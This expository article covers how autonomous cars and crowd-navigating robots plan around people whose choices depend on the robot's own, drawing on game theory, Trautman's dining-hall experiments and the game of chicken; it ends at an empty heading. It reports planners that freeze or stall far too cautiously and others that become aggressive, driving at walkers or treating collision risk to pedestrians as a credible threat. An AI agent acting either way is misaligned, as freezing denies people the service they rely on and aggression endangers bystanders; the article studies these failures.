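# How AI agents should act when others' intentions are unclear and depend on what the agent does

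## Uncertainty about someone who reacts to you

Interactive uncertainty is uncertainty about what another party will do when that party's choice depends partly on one's own. Drivers changing lanes in heavy traffic face it, as do people haggling over the price of a house. AI agents, which are programs that act towards a goal on someone's behalf, face it when they steer a car or negotiate a contract. An agent acts for its *principal*, a person or organisation, and deals with a *counterpart*, whom it does not control. Game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in 1944, supplies most of the concepts used to analyse these situations. Much of the recent evidence comes from robotics, because a self-driving car has to act on guesses about the people around it many times a minute.

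### Three kinds of unknown

Some uncertain events don't depend on what the agent does. A driver's decisions don't affect whether it rains, so the driver only needs a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing among three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death by falling rock, and one carries a 20% risk of a cobra bite. The traveller can easily rank them until a pursuer with a gun appears on the far bank. Then these risks alone no longer determine the best choice, because the pursuer can guess that the traveller will prefer the safe bridge and wait there. The pursuer can also work out any reason the traveller might have for choosing another bridge.

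A person's plan can also be hidden but fixed. For example, a pedestrian in headphones may have decided to catch a bus and will step off the kerb whatever the traffic does. A car's planning software may not know whether she wants the bus or the shop behind her, but her choice doesn't depend on the car's speed, so the software can treat it like rain, as something uncertain that the car can't influence. It is hard to tell such people apart from those who do react. In *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) call road users "unresponsive" if they keep a steady motion whatever others do, and point out that a pedestrian who walks steadily may not have seen the car, or may have seen it and be counting on it to slow down.

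Uncertainty about another person's intentions is interactive only when their choice depends on what the agent does. Whether it is interactive depends more on the situation than on the person. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts a definition that Markkula and colleagues proposed in 2020, under which road users interact when the prospect of wanting the same space at the same time influences their behaviour. Two drivers on different arms of a junction usually do not interact when the traffic lights are working, because the lights determine who goes, but the same drivers do interact when the lights are off.

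Pedestrians facing a car mostly react to what it does. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) collects findings that people slow or pause at the kerb to assess the traffic, often take a slower approach as a sign that the driver is yielding, and set off sooner when a vehicle stops well short of the crossing. Some start to cross, judge the gap too small and retreat. Steady driving also affects pedestrians. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examines 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated before a left-turning vehicle, 14 with human drivers and 9 with automated cars. The human drivers often slowed early. The automated cars tended to hold a smooth speed, and in several cases pedestrians kept slowing down even though the car made no sudden movement, perhaps because they saw no sign that it would yield. Nine cases are too few to establish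 that explanation, but it fits what Wang and colleagues report about slower approaches.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) formally assumes that an agent's actions never directly change another agent's beliefs or goals, and that the other agent's beliefs change only when it observes something. When a car edges forward, a pedestrian has something new to take into account, but she is in as much of a hurry as before. The assumption is a simplification for people, since a pushy driver can make someone angry enough to want something different, but it keeps what a counterpart is like separate from what she chooses to do.

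### Ambiguous intentions, noisy sensors and unclear instructions

Suppose the car's cameras show a woman at the kerb with one foot forward. She may be about to cross, she may be waiting for a friend, or she may intend to cross only if the car slows. Even perfect cameras would not show which, because her behaviour fits all three. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists this ambiguity of intention separately from sensing noise and from the imperfect rationality of the people involved. Sensing noise is the error in measuring whether her foot is 20 or 40 centimetres from the edge, and a better sensor reduces it.

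*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limited knowledge from variability and observation noise, and warns that when knowledge is limited, a model may leave out the outcome that matters. If a planner considers only that a pedestrian will cross or wait, adjusting the probabilities of those two outcomes will not prepare it for a pedestrian who starts, stops in the lane and turns back.

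Unclear instructions are a different problem because they concern what the principal wants. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot told to "Pick up the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples, and of an order to clean "thoroughly" when nobody has said how clean the result should be. A robot can usually ask, and the principal has every reason to answer plainly. A counterpart may be unable to answer, like a stranger across a road, or have good reason not to, like a buyer who wants to keep her budget private. A pedestrian may well also change her decision because a car has moved closer, whereas the principal's meaning doesn't change when the robot moves closer to one of the apples.

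### Types, beliefs and equilibria

Economists encountered the problem of hidden intentions in markets. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it thinks the second firm's costs are, what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on through an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi replaced this series with a single probability distribution. He supposed that chance draws each player from a population of *types*, where a type includes everything private about a player, such as its costs, resources and information. Each player knows its own type, and all players know the odds of the draw. A game of this form is called a *Bayesian game*.

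A counterpart's type is the set of hidden facts that shape its choices, such as its goal, its patience or the lowest price it will accept. The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible type. To update this belief with *Bayes' rule*, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the agent is driving a car and signals to merge, and the driver beside it is equally likely to be obliging or determined. Obliging drivers ease off eight times in ten when they see the signal, and determined drivers two times in ten. If the driver eases off, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so after rescaling, the chance that the driver is obliging rises from 0.5 to 0.8. These rates apply only to drivers who have seen a signal. Without one, both types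 might drive on, and the agent would learn nothing from watching them.

A *best response* is the action that leaves a party best off given what the others do. Parties are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each is playing a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by changing course alone. Two cars meeting at a one-lane bridge have two obvious equilibria, in which either the first car goes and the second waits, or the reverse. The definition doesn't determine which will happen, so the drivers still have to find out. Equilibrium in a Bayesian game is stricter because each type of each player must have a plan that is best on average over the types the others might be.

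To use Harsanyi's device in traffic, Huang and colleagues assume that all road users have watched the same movements and so hold roughly the same beliefs about one another. That is a strong assumption for a pedestrian who has never met a driverless car. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) makes the uncertainty one-sided. In its model, the robot is unsure what the human wants, while the human acts rationally on her true intention.

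In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one party moves first and the other responds, so the leader can choose its move by predicting the response. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes cars that plan this way. Such a car can nudge into a lane because it predicts that the drivers there will slow down, and Sadigh reports that the resulting driving is more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, warn that a planner becomes more aggressive if it always treats its own car as the leader. Such a planner expects other drivers to adapt to avoid a collision, but those drivers haven't been told that they are followers.

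Agents usually plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, then observe again and make a new plan, as in the work of Mustafa and colleagues. The simulated pedestrians that Wang and colleagues built also revise their choices, picking a new action every 0.3 seconds. *Re-planning* over a short horizon makes a wrong first guess much less harmful, provided the agent can undo the first step.

### A car, a crossing and a hesitant pedestrian

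A car approaches a crossing with no markings or lights. A pedestrian at the kerb leans forward, then back. The car can stop, creep forward or keep its speed, and the pedestrian will either step out or wait. The table scores each outcome in seconds of delay, counting fright and hard braking as extra seconds. The numbers are invented.

| Car's action | Cost if she steps out | Cost if she waits | Chance she steps out, given the action | Expected cost, chance fixed at 0.5 | Expected cost, chance given the action |
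|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Creep | 12 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Go | 1,000 | 0 | 0.02 | 500 | 20 |

Stopping delays the car only briefly if the pedestrian crosses at once, but longer if they both wait. Creeping forward causes little trouble if she lets the car pass, but is unpleasant if she doesn't.

One planner forecasts before it plans, so it uses the same 0.5 chance of her stepping out for every action. Stopping then has an average penalty of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 seconds, compared with 7 for creeping and 500 for going, so the car stops. Another planner uses a *response model*, which predicts what the other party will do for each action the agent might take. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) states the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The penalty for stopping is still 6, but creeping falls to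 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 and going falls to 20, so the car creeps.

The first planner correctly forecast that half of all pedestrians in this invented world step out in front of a stopped car. Its mistake was using the same 0.5 for the rows where the car does not stop. More generally, according to *INTERACT* (2026), a forecast that ignores the car's own plan amounts to assuming that no one will react, which makes the planner too cautious and, at worst, causes it to freeze.

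The second planner's preference for creeping over stopping is fairly robust, since the chance of the pedestrian stepping out in front of a creeping car could double to 0.4 before the two options tied. Its rejection of going is much more sensitive to the response model's estimates. If the model put the chance of her stepping out in front of a car that goes at 0.3% instead of 2%, going would have an expected loss of 3 seconds and would beat creeping. To be 95% confident that the true figure is below the break-even point of 0.4%, an engineer would need about 750 such encounters in which no pedestrian stepped out. A model built on the assumption that people always get out of the way sets the chance at zero, which would lead the planner to drive through.

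The sizes of the penalties matter as much as the probabilities. Measuring them in seconds follows *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), in which 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle. Pedestrians were more likely to give way the closer they came to the point of conflict, and the model that best fitted their choices set the penalty for a collision at only 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a penalty in the millions in real traffic. But their vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, with a safety passenger ready to cut the power, and people may have been avoiding only an intrusion into their personal space. If the penalty in the table were 3 instead of 1,000, both planners would choose to go.

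The chances in the fourth column are also claims about cause and effect. Suppose an engineer took the 0.2 from recordings of human drivers. Those drivers may have crept mainly past people who were looking at their phones and would have stayed on the kerb anyway. Ma and colleagues stress that a prediction conditioned on an action does not by itself show what the action would cause, since recordings contain only the outcomes of actions that somebody took. To estimate the effect of creeping, the engineer also needs controlled experiments or openly stated causal assumptions.

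### Assertive or aggressive

Creeping is more assertive than stopping. An agent is *assertive* to the extent that it acts on its own claim before the counterpart has shown that it will give way. It is *aggressive* when it imposes risks or burdens that it has no claim to impose. Sarkar and colleagues draw a similar distinction based on right of way, calling the same hard acceleration assertive in a driver who has priority and aggressive in one who does not. They are right to consider the claim as well as the manner, but right of way does not entitle a driver to injure anyone, so a driver with priority who accelerates at someone already in the lane is being aggressive.

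Priority at an unmarked crossing varies from place to place. If the car has priority, creeping forward is mildly assertive, since the pedestrian loses a few seconds and the car can still stop. If the pedestrian has priority, creeping forward to discourage her denies her the right to go first, even though every number in the table stays the same. Going through is aggressive in both cases, because priority doesn't entitle anyone to impose a one-in-fifty chance of having her in front of a moving car.

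Better planning alone does not stop a car from being too aggressive. *Anca Dragan Teaches Automated Vehicles a Lesson in Manners* (2017), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, quotes research in which cars went from too conservative to too aggressive as engineers got better at optimising them. The researchers proposed adding courtesy towards other drivers to what the car optimises. Penalising the car for frightening the pedestrian is a small step of the same sort.

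Bargaining has the same structure. Suppose a seller asks for 900 and refuses to lower the price. The buyer has privately decided to pay at most 950, which negotiators call her reservation value, but she would have offered a more flexible seller 850. She may now pay 900. If she does, the seller learns that her limit is at least 900, but she accepted partly because the seller was firm. Another buyer with the same limit might take offence and leave, and the seller would be wrong to conclude that 900 was above her limit.

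## Why a cautious planner freezes in a crowd

A planner that ignores how people react to it wastes a few seconds with one pedestrian at a kerb, but in a crowd it can stop a robot completely. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings get complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People get through the same crowds, so a way through usually exists.

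A simple planner may freeze partly because it forecasts people's movements poorly. It assumes that each person will keep her current speed and direction, with some random changes, so the area where she might be grows with every second it looks ahead. In a busy room, these areas soon cover the floor. If each of 20 people has an independent 10% chance of blocking a route, the chance that the route stays clear is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Some engineers responded with more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others capped the growth of the uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would soon look again and re-plan. Both remedies help in thin crowds, but Trautman (2013) argued in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that no improvement in forecasting individuals can cure freezing.

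### Why perfect forecasts don't help

The argument starts from what the planner minimises. Write r for a path the robot might take, and h₁, …, hₙ for the paths of n people. The expected cost of r is

J(r) = Σ P(h₁, …, hₙ) × C(r, h₁, …, hₙ)

The sum runs over every combination of paths the people might take. P is the probability of a combination, given what the robot has observed so far, and C is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The robot's path r appears in C but not in P, so the forecast of the people's paths stays the same wherever the robot goes.

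Now suppose the forecast is perfect. One combination of paths has probability 1, the sum shrinks to a single term, and the planner has to find a route through the floor those paths leave free. Adding people to a room of fixed size can only reduce that space. With enough people, every route hits somebody, and the lowest achievable cost grows without bound as more arrive. Uncertainty can only make matters worse, because on average a planner that guesses people's paths can't do better than one that knows them.

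The proof doesn't establish how many people it takes to freeze the planner. It also assumes that their paths eventually fill the room, whereas people often walk in streams with space between them. "Perfect" here means only that the planner knows where everyone will walk if the robot doesn't affect them. A forecast that included people stepping aside would have to depend on r.

Trautman gives the example of a few people blocking a robot's way by walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose four people, each 50 centimetres wide, walk abreast down a corridor 3 metres wide, with 20 centimetres between neighbours and at each wall. A robot 40 centimetres wide doesn't fit through any of the gaps, so even with a perfect forecast of four straight paths, it has to stop or turn back. But if the two people in the middle each move 15 centimetres outwards, the gap between them grows to 50 centimetres and the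 robot fits. Trautman found people doing much the same in video from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, where a group walking abreast opened up once they saw someone coming the other way.

### Three ways to model the crowd

The proof uses a model in which people do not adjust their paths to the robot. This gives people priority, because the robot may use only the space they would have left free anyway.

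Another option is to make the forecast depend on the robot's path, so that P(h₁, …, hₙ) becomes P(h₁, …, hₙ | r). If the model assumes that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks, the robot's best plan in the corridor is to drive straight at the four walkers. Trautman warns that such a robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous, because its model treats the crowd as something the robot can fully control. Response models, including those used in leader-follower planning, can avoid this by allowing for the possibility that some people will hold their course, as the creeping car's model did.

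Trautman's preferred option is one joint distribution over all the paths, with the robot as one more walker. He called his version *interacting Gaussian processes*:

P(r, h₁, …, hₙ) = (1/Z) × ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) × P(r) × P(h₁) × … × P(hₙ)

Each separate term, such as P(h₁), is a forecast for one walker alone. It takes the form of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, with a most likely path and a spread around it. Z rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term ψ joins the separate forecasts together. It is a product with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

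1 − α × exp(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers, and s is a safety distance, which Trautman set to the closest that pedestrians came to one another. The strength of the effect is α, which is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers occupy the same spot, about 0.4 when they are one safety distance apart, and 0.99 at three safety distances. Any combination of paths in which two walkers come too close therefore becomes very unlikely.

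The planner looks for the most probable combination, moves the robot one step along its own path in that combination, and then re-plans. In the corridor, a combination of five straight paths would include a collision, so ψ makes it very improbable. A combination in which the middle two people shift by 15 centimetres stays close to the forecast for each person and keeps most of its probability, so the robot goes forward.

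If someone refuses to move or has not seen the robot, the model still predicts at first that she will make room. As the robot approaches and she keeps straight on, the new observations outweigh that prediction, and the most probable combination of paths becomes one in which the robot goes round her. Trautman reports seeing this in his experiments. But his robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second and could stop in about half a second, within about 15 centimetres. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres in half a second, so its planner must determine much earlier whether someone will yield.

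### The dining hall experiment

Trautman first tried the joint model on ten episodes from the Zurich video. In each, the planner had the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming crowd. The joint model's paths were about 2% shorter than the pedestrians' on average, while a planner that ignored cooperation took paths about 6% longer. The test was lenient because the pedestrian had already opened a gap in the crowd.

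The live experiment took place in Chandler dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where lunchtime crowds could be shoulder to shoulder, at more than one person per square metre. The robot, a wheeled base with a tablet for a face and a sun hat, had to cross 6 metres between the pizza, the buffet and the soda fountain. Signs warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it. Over about three months, Trautman recorded 488 runs in which the robot was steered either by one of four planners or by one of six people using a remote control.

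| Who or what steered | How it dealt with people | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative planner | Forecast each person's path from several likely destinations, ignoring reactions to the robot | 126 | 63% |
| Single-goal interacting planner | Joint model with simpler forecasts of individuals | 89 | 28% |
| Multi-goal interacting planner | Joint model with several likely destinations per person | 108 | 19% |
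| Reactive planner | Kept to a straight line and slowed or stopped when a collision looked likely | 80 | – |
| Human drivers | Own judgement | 85 | None, by definition |

Trautman followed the robot with an emergency stop. He counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of a person or an object and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision.

The single-goal planner is the best test of the theory. Its forecasts of individuals were cruder than the noncooperative planner's, but it was unsafe less than half as often. This result would be expected if the noncooperative planner's problem is a lack of cooperation rather than poor forecasting.

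The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal planner, but this overstates the benefit of modelling cooperation because the noncooperative planner faced denser crowds. The four densest of Trautman's groups made up 46% of its runs, against 19% of the multi-goal planner's. If the multi-goal planner had faced the same mix of crowds and failed at its observed rate for each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. By this estimate, modelling cooperation still roughly halved the rate of unsafe runs.

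Caution made the noncooperative planner dangerous. It rarely found a path through the middle of the room, so it often sent the robot creeping along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The reactive planner froze in dense crowds, hardly moving until people had left, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes the multi-goal planner as comparable with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre. Its crossing times were comparable in the runs it completed, but its safety was not. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner compared on safety failed consistently, and the multi-goal planner was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two densest groups. The drivers also found such crowds extremely difficult,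 but nobody had to stop them.

The experiment covered one room and one slow robot, which got people's positions from three ceiling cameras instead of its own sensors. Trautman knew which planner was running when he decided whether to press the stop button, and his presence a few metres behind the robot may have changed how people behaved. When blocked, the robot kept turning on the spot in search of a path if it was running the multi-goal planner. With the reactive planner it stood still, and diners could not easily tell whether it was waiting or switched off. Some of the difference between these two planners' results may come from how people interpreted the robot's movements.

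### Objections to the interaction term

In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) agree that walkers cooperate but object to how the formula represents it. Its hand-written rule based on distance may not produce movements that people find natural, and its basic version assumes the robot knows everyone's destination. They instead trained a model on recordings to predict a walker's velocity from her goal and the number of people in each part of the space around her. The model predicted paths better than an existing method over longer horizons, but they tested it on recorded pedestrians, not with a robot among people.

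The other critic was Trautman himself, who objected in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) that his original interaction term applies the same safety distance to everyone, although some people are more willing to change course than others. He also addressed how much computation a joint plan requires. If a planner samples whole paths, the number of samples it needs grows as 2²ⁿᵀ for n people and T time steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for five people and ten steps. Working with families of paths, such as passing someone on the left or on the right, reduces the growth to 2ⁿ, or 32 for five people.

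According to the same paper, ignoring interaction can make a robot too aggressive as well as too cautious. As a shortcut, a planner might divide the floor into free lanes based on where people are standing now, then search only those lanes. If somebody is about to walk into a lane, the robot heads for space that will soon be occupied.

Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, removed the adjustable numbers from the interaction term. Their version calculates how strongly two walkers affect each other from the forecasts alone, and treats a wide spread around someone's likely path as flexibility. Over 242 runs on the Zurich recordings, its safety and efficiency were competitive with those of human walkers. Its weakness is that a forecast can also be wide because the robot has barely seen someone, which is no evidence that she is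 willing to step aside.

Trautman and Patel also distrusted simulated crowds. One of Trautman's earlier planners had no collisions in a popular simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) showed the same contrast. They attributed the difference to simulated people getting out of the way too readily. Recordings have the opposite problem, because a recorded pedestrian can't react to the robot at all.

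### Freezing in recent work

Freezing is still an open problem. *TASC* (2026), on service robots, attributes it, much as Trautman and Krause did, to not modelling how people make room. Many robots now plan for some cooperation. For example, ORCA, a widely used method, is based on the assumption that each party will do half of the avoiding.

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption fails. They ran five planners, including ORCA, against simulated people who reacted to the robot and against replayed recordings of people who didn't. No planner hit anyone in the reacting crowds. On the main set of recordings, ORCA collided in 26% of runs, and the others in between 9% and 71%. A planner may therefore avoid collisions in simulation only because the simulated people move out of its way.

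HiCrowd avoids freezing by joining a group of people who are heading roughly the right way. A learned policy picks a point to follow, and a short-range controller steers towards it. On the main recordings, the robot stood still in 0.1% of time steps, compared with 5.6% when the controller headed straight for the goal. The controller forecasts that people will keep their current velocity, so HiCrowd reduces freezing without predicting that anyone will make room. This is consistent with Trautman's proof, which assumes that people's paths fill the floor, whereas a moving stream leaves space behind each walker. HiCrowd may work less well in a place like the Caltech dining hall, where people crossed in every direction and streams rarely formed.

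Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a busy science museum and saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, the robot moved only while a person held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the person. Their measure of freezing, the share of time at zero speed, also doesn't count needless detours, which Trautman and Krause included. In one of their simulated examples, a learned planner avoided the crowd entirely by taking a long detour.

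Going around a crowd is sometimes sensible. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, predict where people will gather and route a robot, such as a museum guide, around the congestion. That suits a robot with several stops and some choice of route, but it doesn't help one whose only way out is a crowded doorway.

Some benchmarks assume that people won't react to the robot, which is the assumption that causes freezing. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) contains 20 people who avoid one another but never react to the robot. This prevents the robot from succeeding by barging through and relying on people to move, but it also means that a planner trained there never encounters anyone who makes room. The simulated crowd is also sparse, at about 0.14 people per square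 metre, a quarter of the density at which Trautman's reactive planner failed. According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests at densities outside those used in development, so it is unclear whether they would succeed in denser crowds.

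## Contested priority and the agent that always yields

Trautman's planner relies on people making room for a robot, but they may stop once they learn that it always gives way. If a car brakes for anyone in its path, pedestrians have a reason to walk in front of it, and on a busy street it might make no progress even if it forecasts their movements well. Game theorists analyse contests over who goes first as the game of *chicken*, named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

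### Two parties and one gap

Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment, and no rule determines who has priority. Each decides whether to go or yield without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented losses in seconds.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | 1,000 each | Car 0, pedestrian 4 |
| Car yields | Car 4, pedestrian 0 | 8 each |

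If the car is sure to go, the pedestrian's best response is to yield, because she then loses 4 seconds instead of 1,000. If she is sure to yield, the car's best response is to go, because it then loses nothing instead of 8 seconds. "Car goes, pedestrian yields" is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is the reverse. Each party prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, and nothing in the table favours one equilibrium over the other.

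The game also has a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both parties choose at random. If the car goes with probability p, the pedestrian expects to lose 1,000p seconds by going and 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p seconds by yielding. These are equal when p = 8/1004, or about 0.8%. The costs are symmetric, so she also goes with probability 0.8%. Both wait in about 98% of rounds, exactly one goes in 1.6%, and they crash about once in 15,750 rounds. Each loses almost 8 seconds per round on average, twice what it would lose if it always yielded and the other always went.

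If a crash is as bad for each side as a delay of C seconds, each side goes with probability 8/(C + 4). At C = 20, each goes a third of the time, so they both wait in 44% of rounds and collide in 11%. At C = 1,000,000, each goes about once in 125,000 rounds, so they almost always both wait. A worse crash makes both sides more careful but doesn't help them settle who goes first. People usually end such a wait by waving or edging forward.

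### The exploitation argument

A pedestrian facing this table does better by going whenever she thinks the car's chance of going is below 0.8%. If she knows that it always yields, she should always go. In Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, and in Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, this reasoning becomes a warning about automated cars. The argument needs five premises:

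1. The car stops for anyone in its path if it has room to brake.
2. Pedestrians can recognise it as that kind of car.
3. They trust it to stop.
4. They care only about saving time.
5. They face no social or legal penalty for stepping out.

If all five hold, pedestrians will step out at every encounter, but there must also be enough of them to stop the car from making any progress. Suppose people arrive at random and the car needs 5 clear seconds. If one person arrives every 10 seconds on average, 61% of 5-second intervals are clear, but at an average of one per second, fewer than 1% are.

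Some robotaxis no longer fit the first premise. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at the robotaxi company Waymo, as saying that the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones are disruptive. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes the journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who tried to cross in front of Waymos more than 20 times at a crossing in San Francisco. They stopped about three times in ten, but he could make one stop by darting into the street. Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Fowler's attempts at a single crossing can't establish how the cars behave in general.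 But even an assertive car gives people a reason to push in if it stops more reliably for those who do than for those who wait.

Robotaxis are easy to recognise while they have conspicuous sensors and nobody at the wheel. Recognising them helps a pedestrian less in mixed traffic, because the car in the next lane may have a human driver. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) sets its scenario in 2050, when most cars drive themselves, and requires pedestrians to leave the car enough distance to see them and brake.

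When the possible loss is large, a pedestrian needs very strong trust that the car will yield. Someone who considers a crash as bad as losing a million seconds should step out only if she thinks the car would fail to yield less than once in 125,000 such encounters. Waymo reports that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, but that figure doesn't measure the risk of suddenly stepping in front of one. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock near a school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety investigator. Ordinary doubt about whether a car will stop may deter many people from stepping out, even if nobody programs the car to threaten them.

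People care about more than time. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) analysed video of pedestrians around a vehicle in a space without separate lanes. The most common behaviour was curious gazing, at 42%. Some people moved aside, and two gestured for the vehicle to go first. Other motives make exploitation more likely. In Soni and Fox's crossing experiment, the safety passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

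Penalties vary from place to place and can change. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes one of three futures Millard-Ball considers, in which fines and liability for accidents keep pedestrians off the road. California instead cut back jaywalking enforcement in 2023, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *The Waymo Problem*. Social pressure may also be weaker without a driver to get angry. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts, without offering measurements, that cyclists will stop checking before they merge and that delivery drivers will double-park in front of robotaxis.

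*Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) describes the best test of the whole argument, trials of automated minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped for anyone who stepped in front of them. After a few days some pedestrians apparently learnt this and began stepping out on purpose, but only about once every three hours. This confirms that some people will exploit a vehicle that always stops, but it is very far from everyone doing so at every encounter, though the habit might spread over years.

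More recently, riders in China interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described robotaxis as overly cautious and said that other vehicles cut in front of them. One recalled seeing a robotaxi stopped for more than 30 minutes. These interviews don't show how common such problems are, and delays may have causes other than drivers exploiting the robotaxi's caution. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that a self-driving car's hesitant movements can leave everyone unsure who will go.

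### Sequential chicken

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each party can watch the other slow down. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extends the game of chicken to a series of turns. Its *sequential chicken* model divides the two paths into squares and measures each party's distance in squares from the point where the paths cross. On every turn, both parties simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). The model has two parameters: U_time, the value of saving one turn, and U_crash, the much larger loss from a collision. Their ratio determines how much risk a party will accept to save time.

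Write v(y, x) for the pair of outcomes the car and the pedestrian can expect when they are y and x squares away and both play optimally. It is the equilibrium value of a small game whose four entries are themselves the values of later games:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Car fast | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

A computer solves the games nearest the crossing point first and works backwards. In Soni and Fox's version, a collision occurs if both parties are within one square of the crossing point. Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they collide at once. If both go slow, they reach two squares, from which every choice leads to a collision on the next turn. If they choose different speeds, the faster one gets through first. Ignoring the penalty for delay, each should toss a coin to choose its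 speed, and half of these encounters end in a collision. That poor expected result becomes one entry in the table for four squares away, which gives both sides a reason to settle sooner who goes first.

Far from the crossing, both parties usually go fast. As they approach, each becomes more likely to yield on any given turn. Once only one has yielded, the contest is over and both go fast, with the one that didn't yield passing first. Fox and colleagues concluded that when position is the only signal of intent, optimal play by both sides must include a non-zero probability that neither yields in time and they collide. Camara and Fox treat this small risk as a *credible threat*. The car would actually carry it out and pedestrians believe that it would, so some of them let the car through.

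The conclusion depends heavily on what the model leaves out. Parties can't steer, signal or stop. Soni and Fox explain that the model excludes complete stops to keep its solutions finite, since two stopped parties might wait forever. Mutual waiting, which happens in 98% of rounds in the simple game, is therefore impossible, and two parties who keep yielding eventually collide. A real car that has slowed to a crawl can stop, so the model does not prove that every car must risk hitting people to make progress. Soni and Fox also point out that if the squares were very small and both sides knew all positions and speeds exactly, one would always be slightly closer and would go first.

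Greater vulnerability doesn't determine who will yield either, because that depends on which equilibrium people settle into. Camara and Fox report that when a collision would harm the pedestrian more than the car, she yields more often in their solution. In the mixed equilibrium of the simple game, however, the car goes just often enough to leave the pedestrian indifferent between going and yielding. If a crash would harm her more, the car goes less often and her own odds of going stay the same.

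### Fitting the model to people

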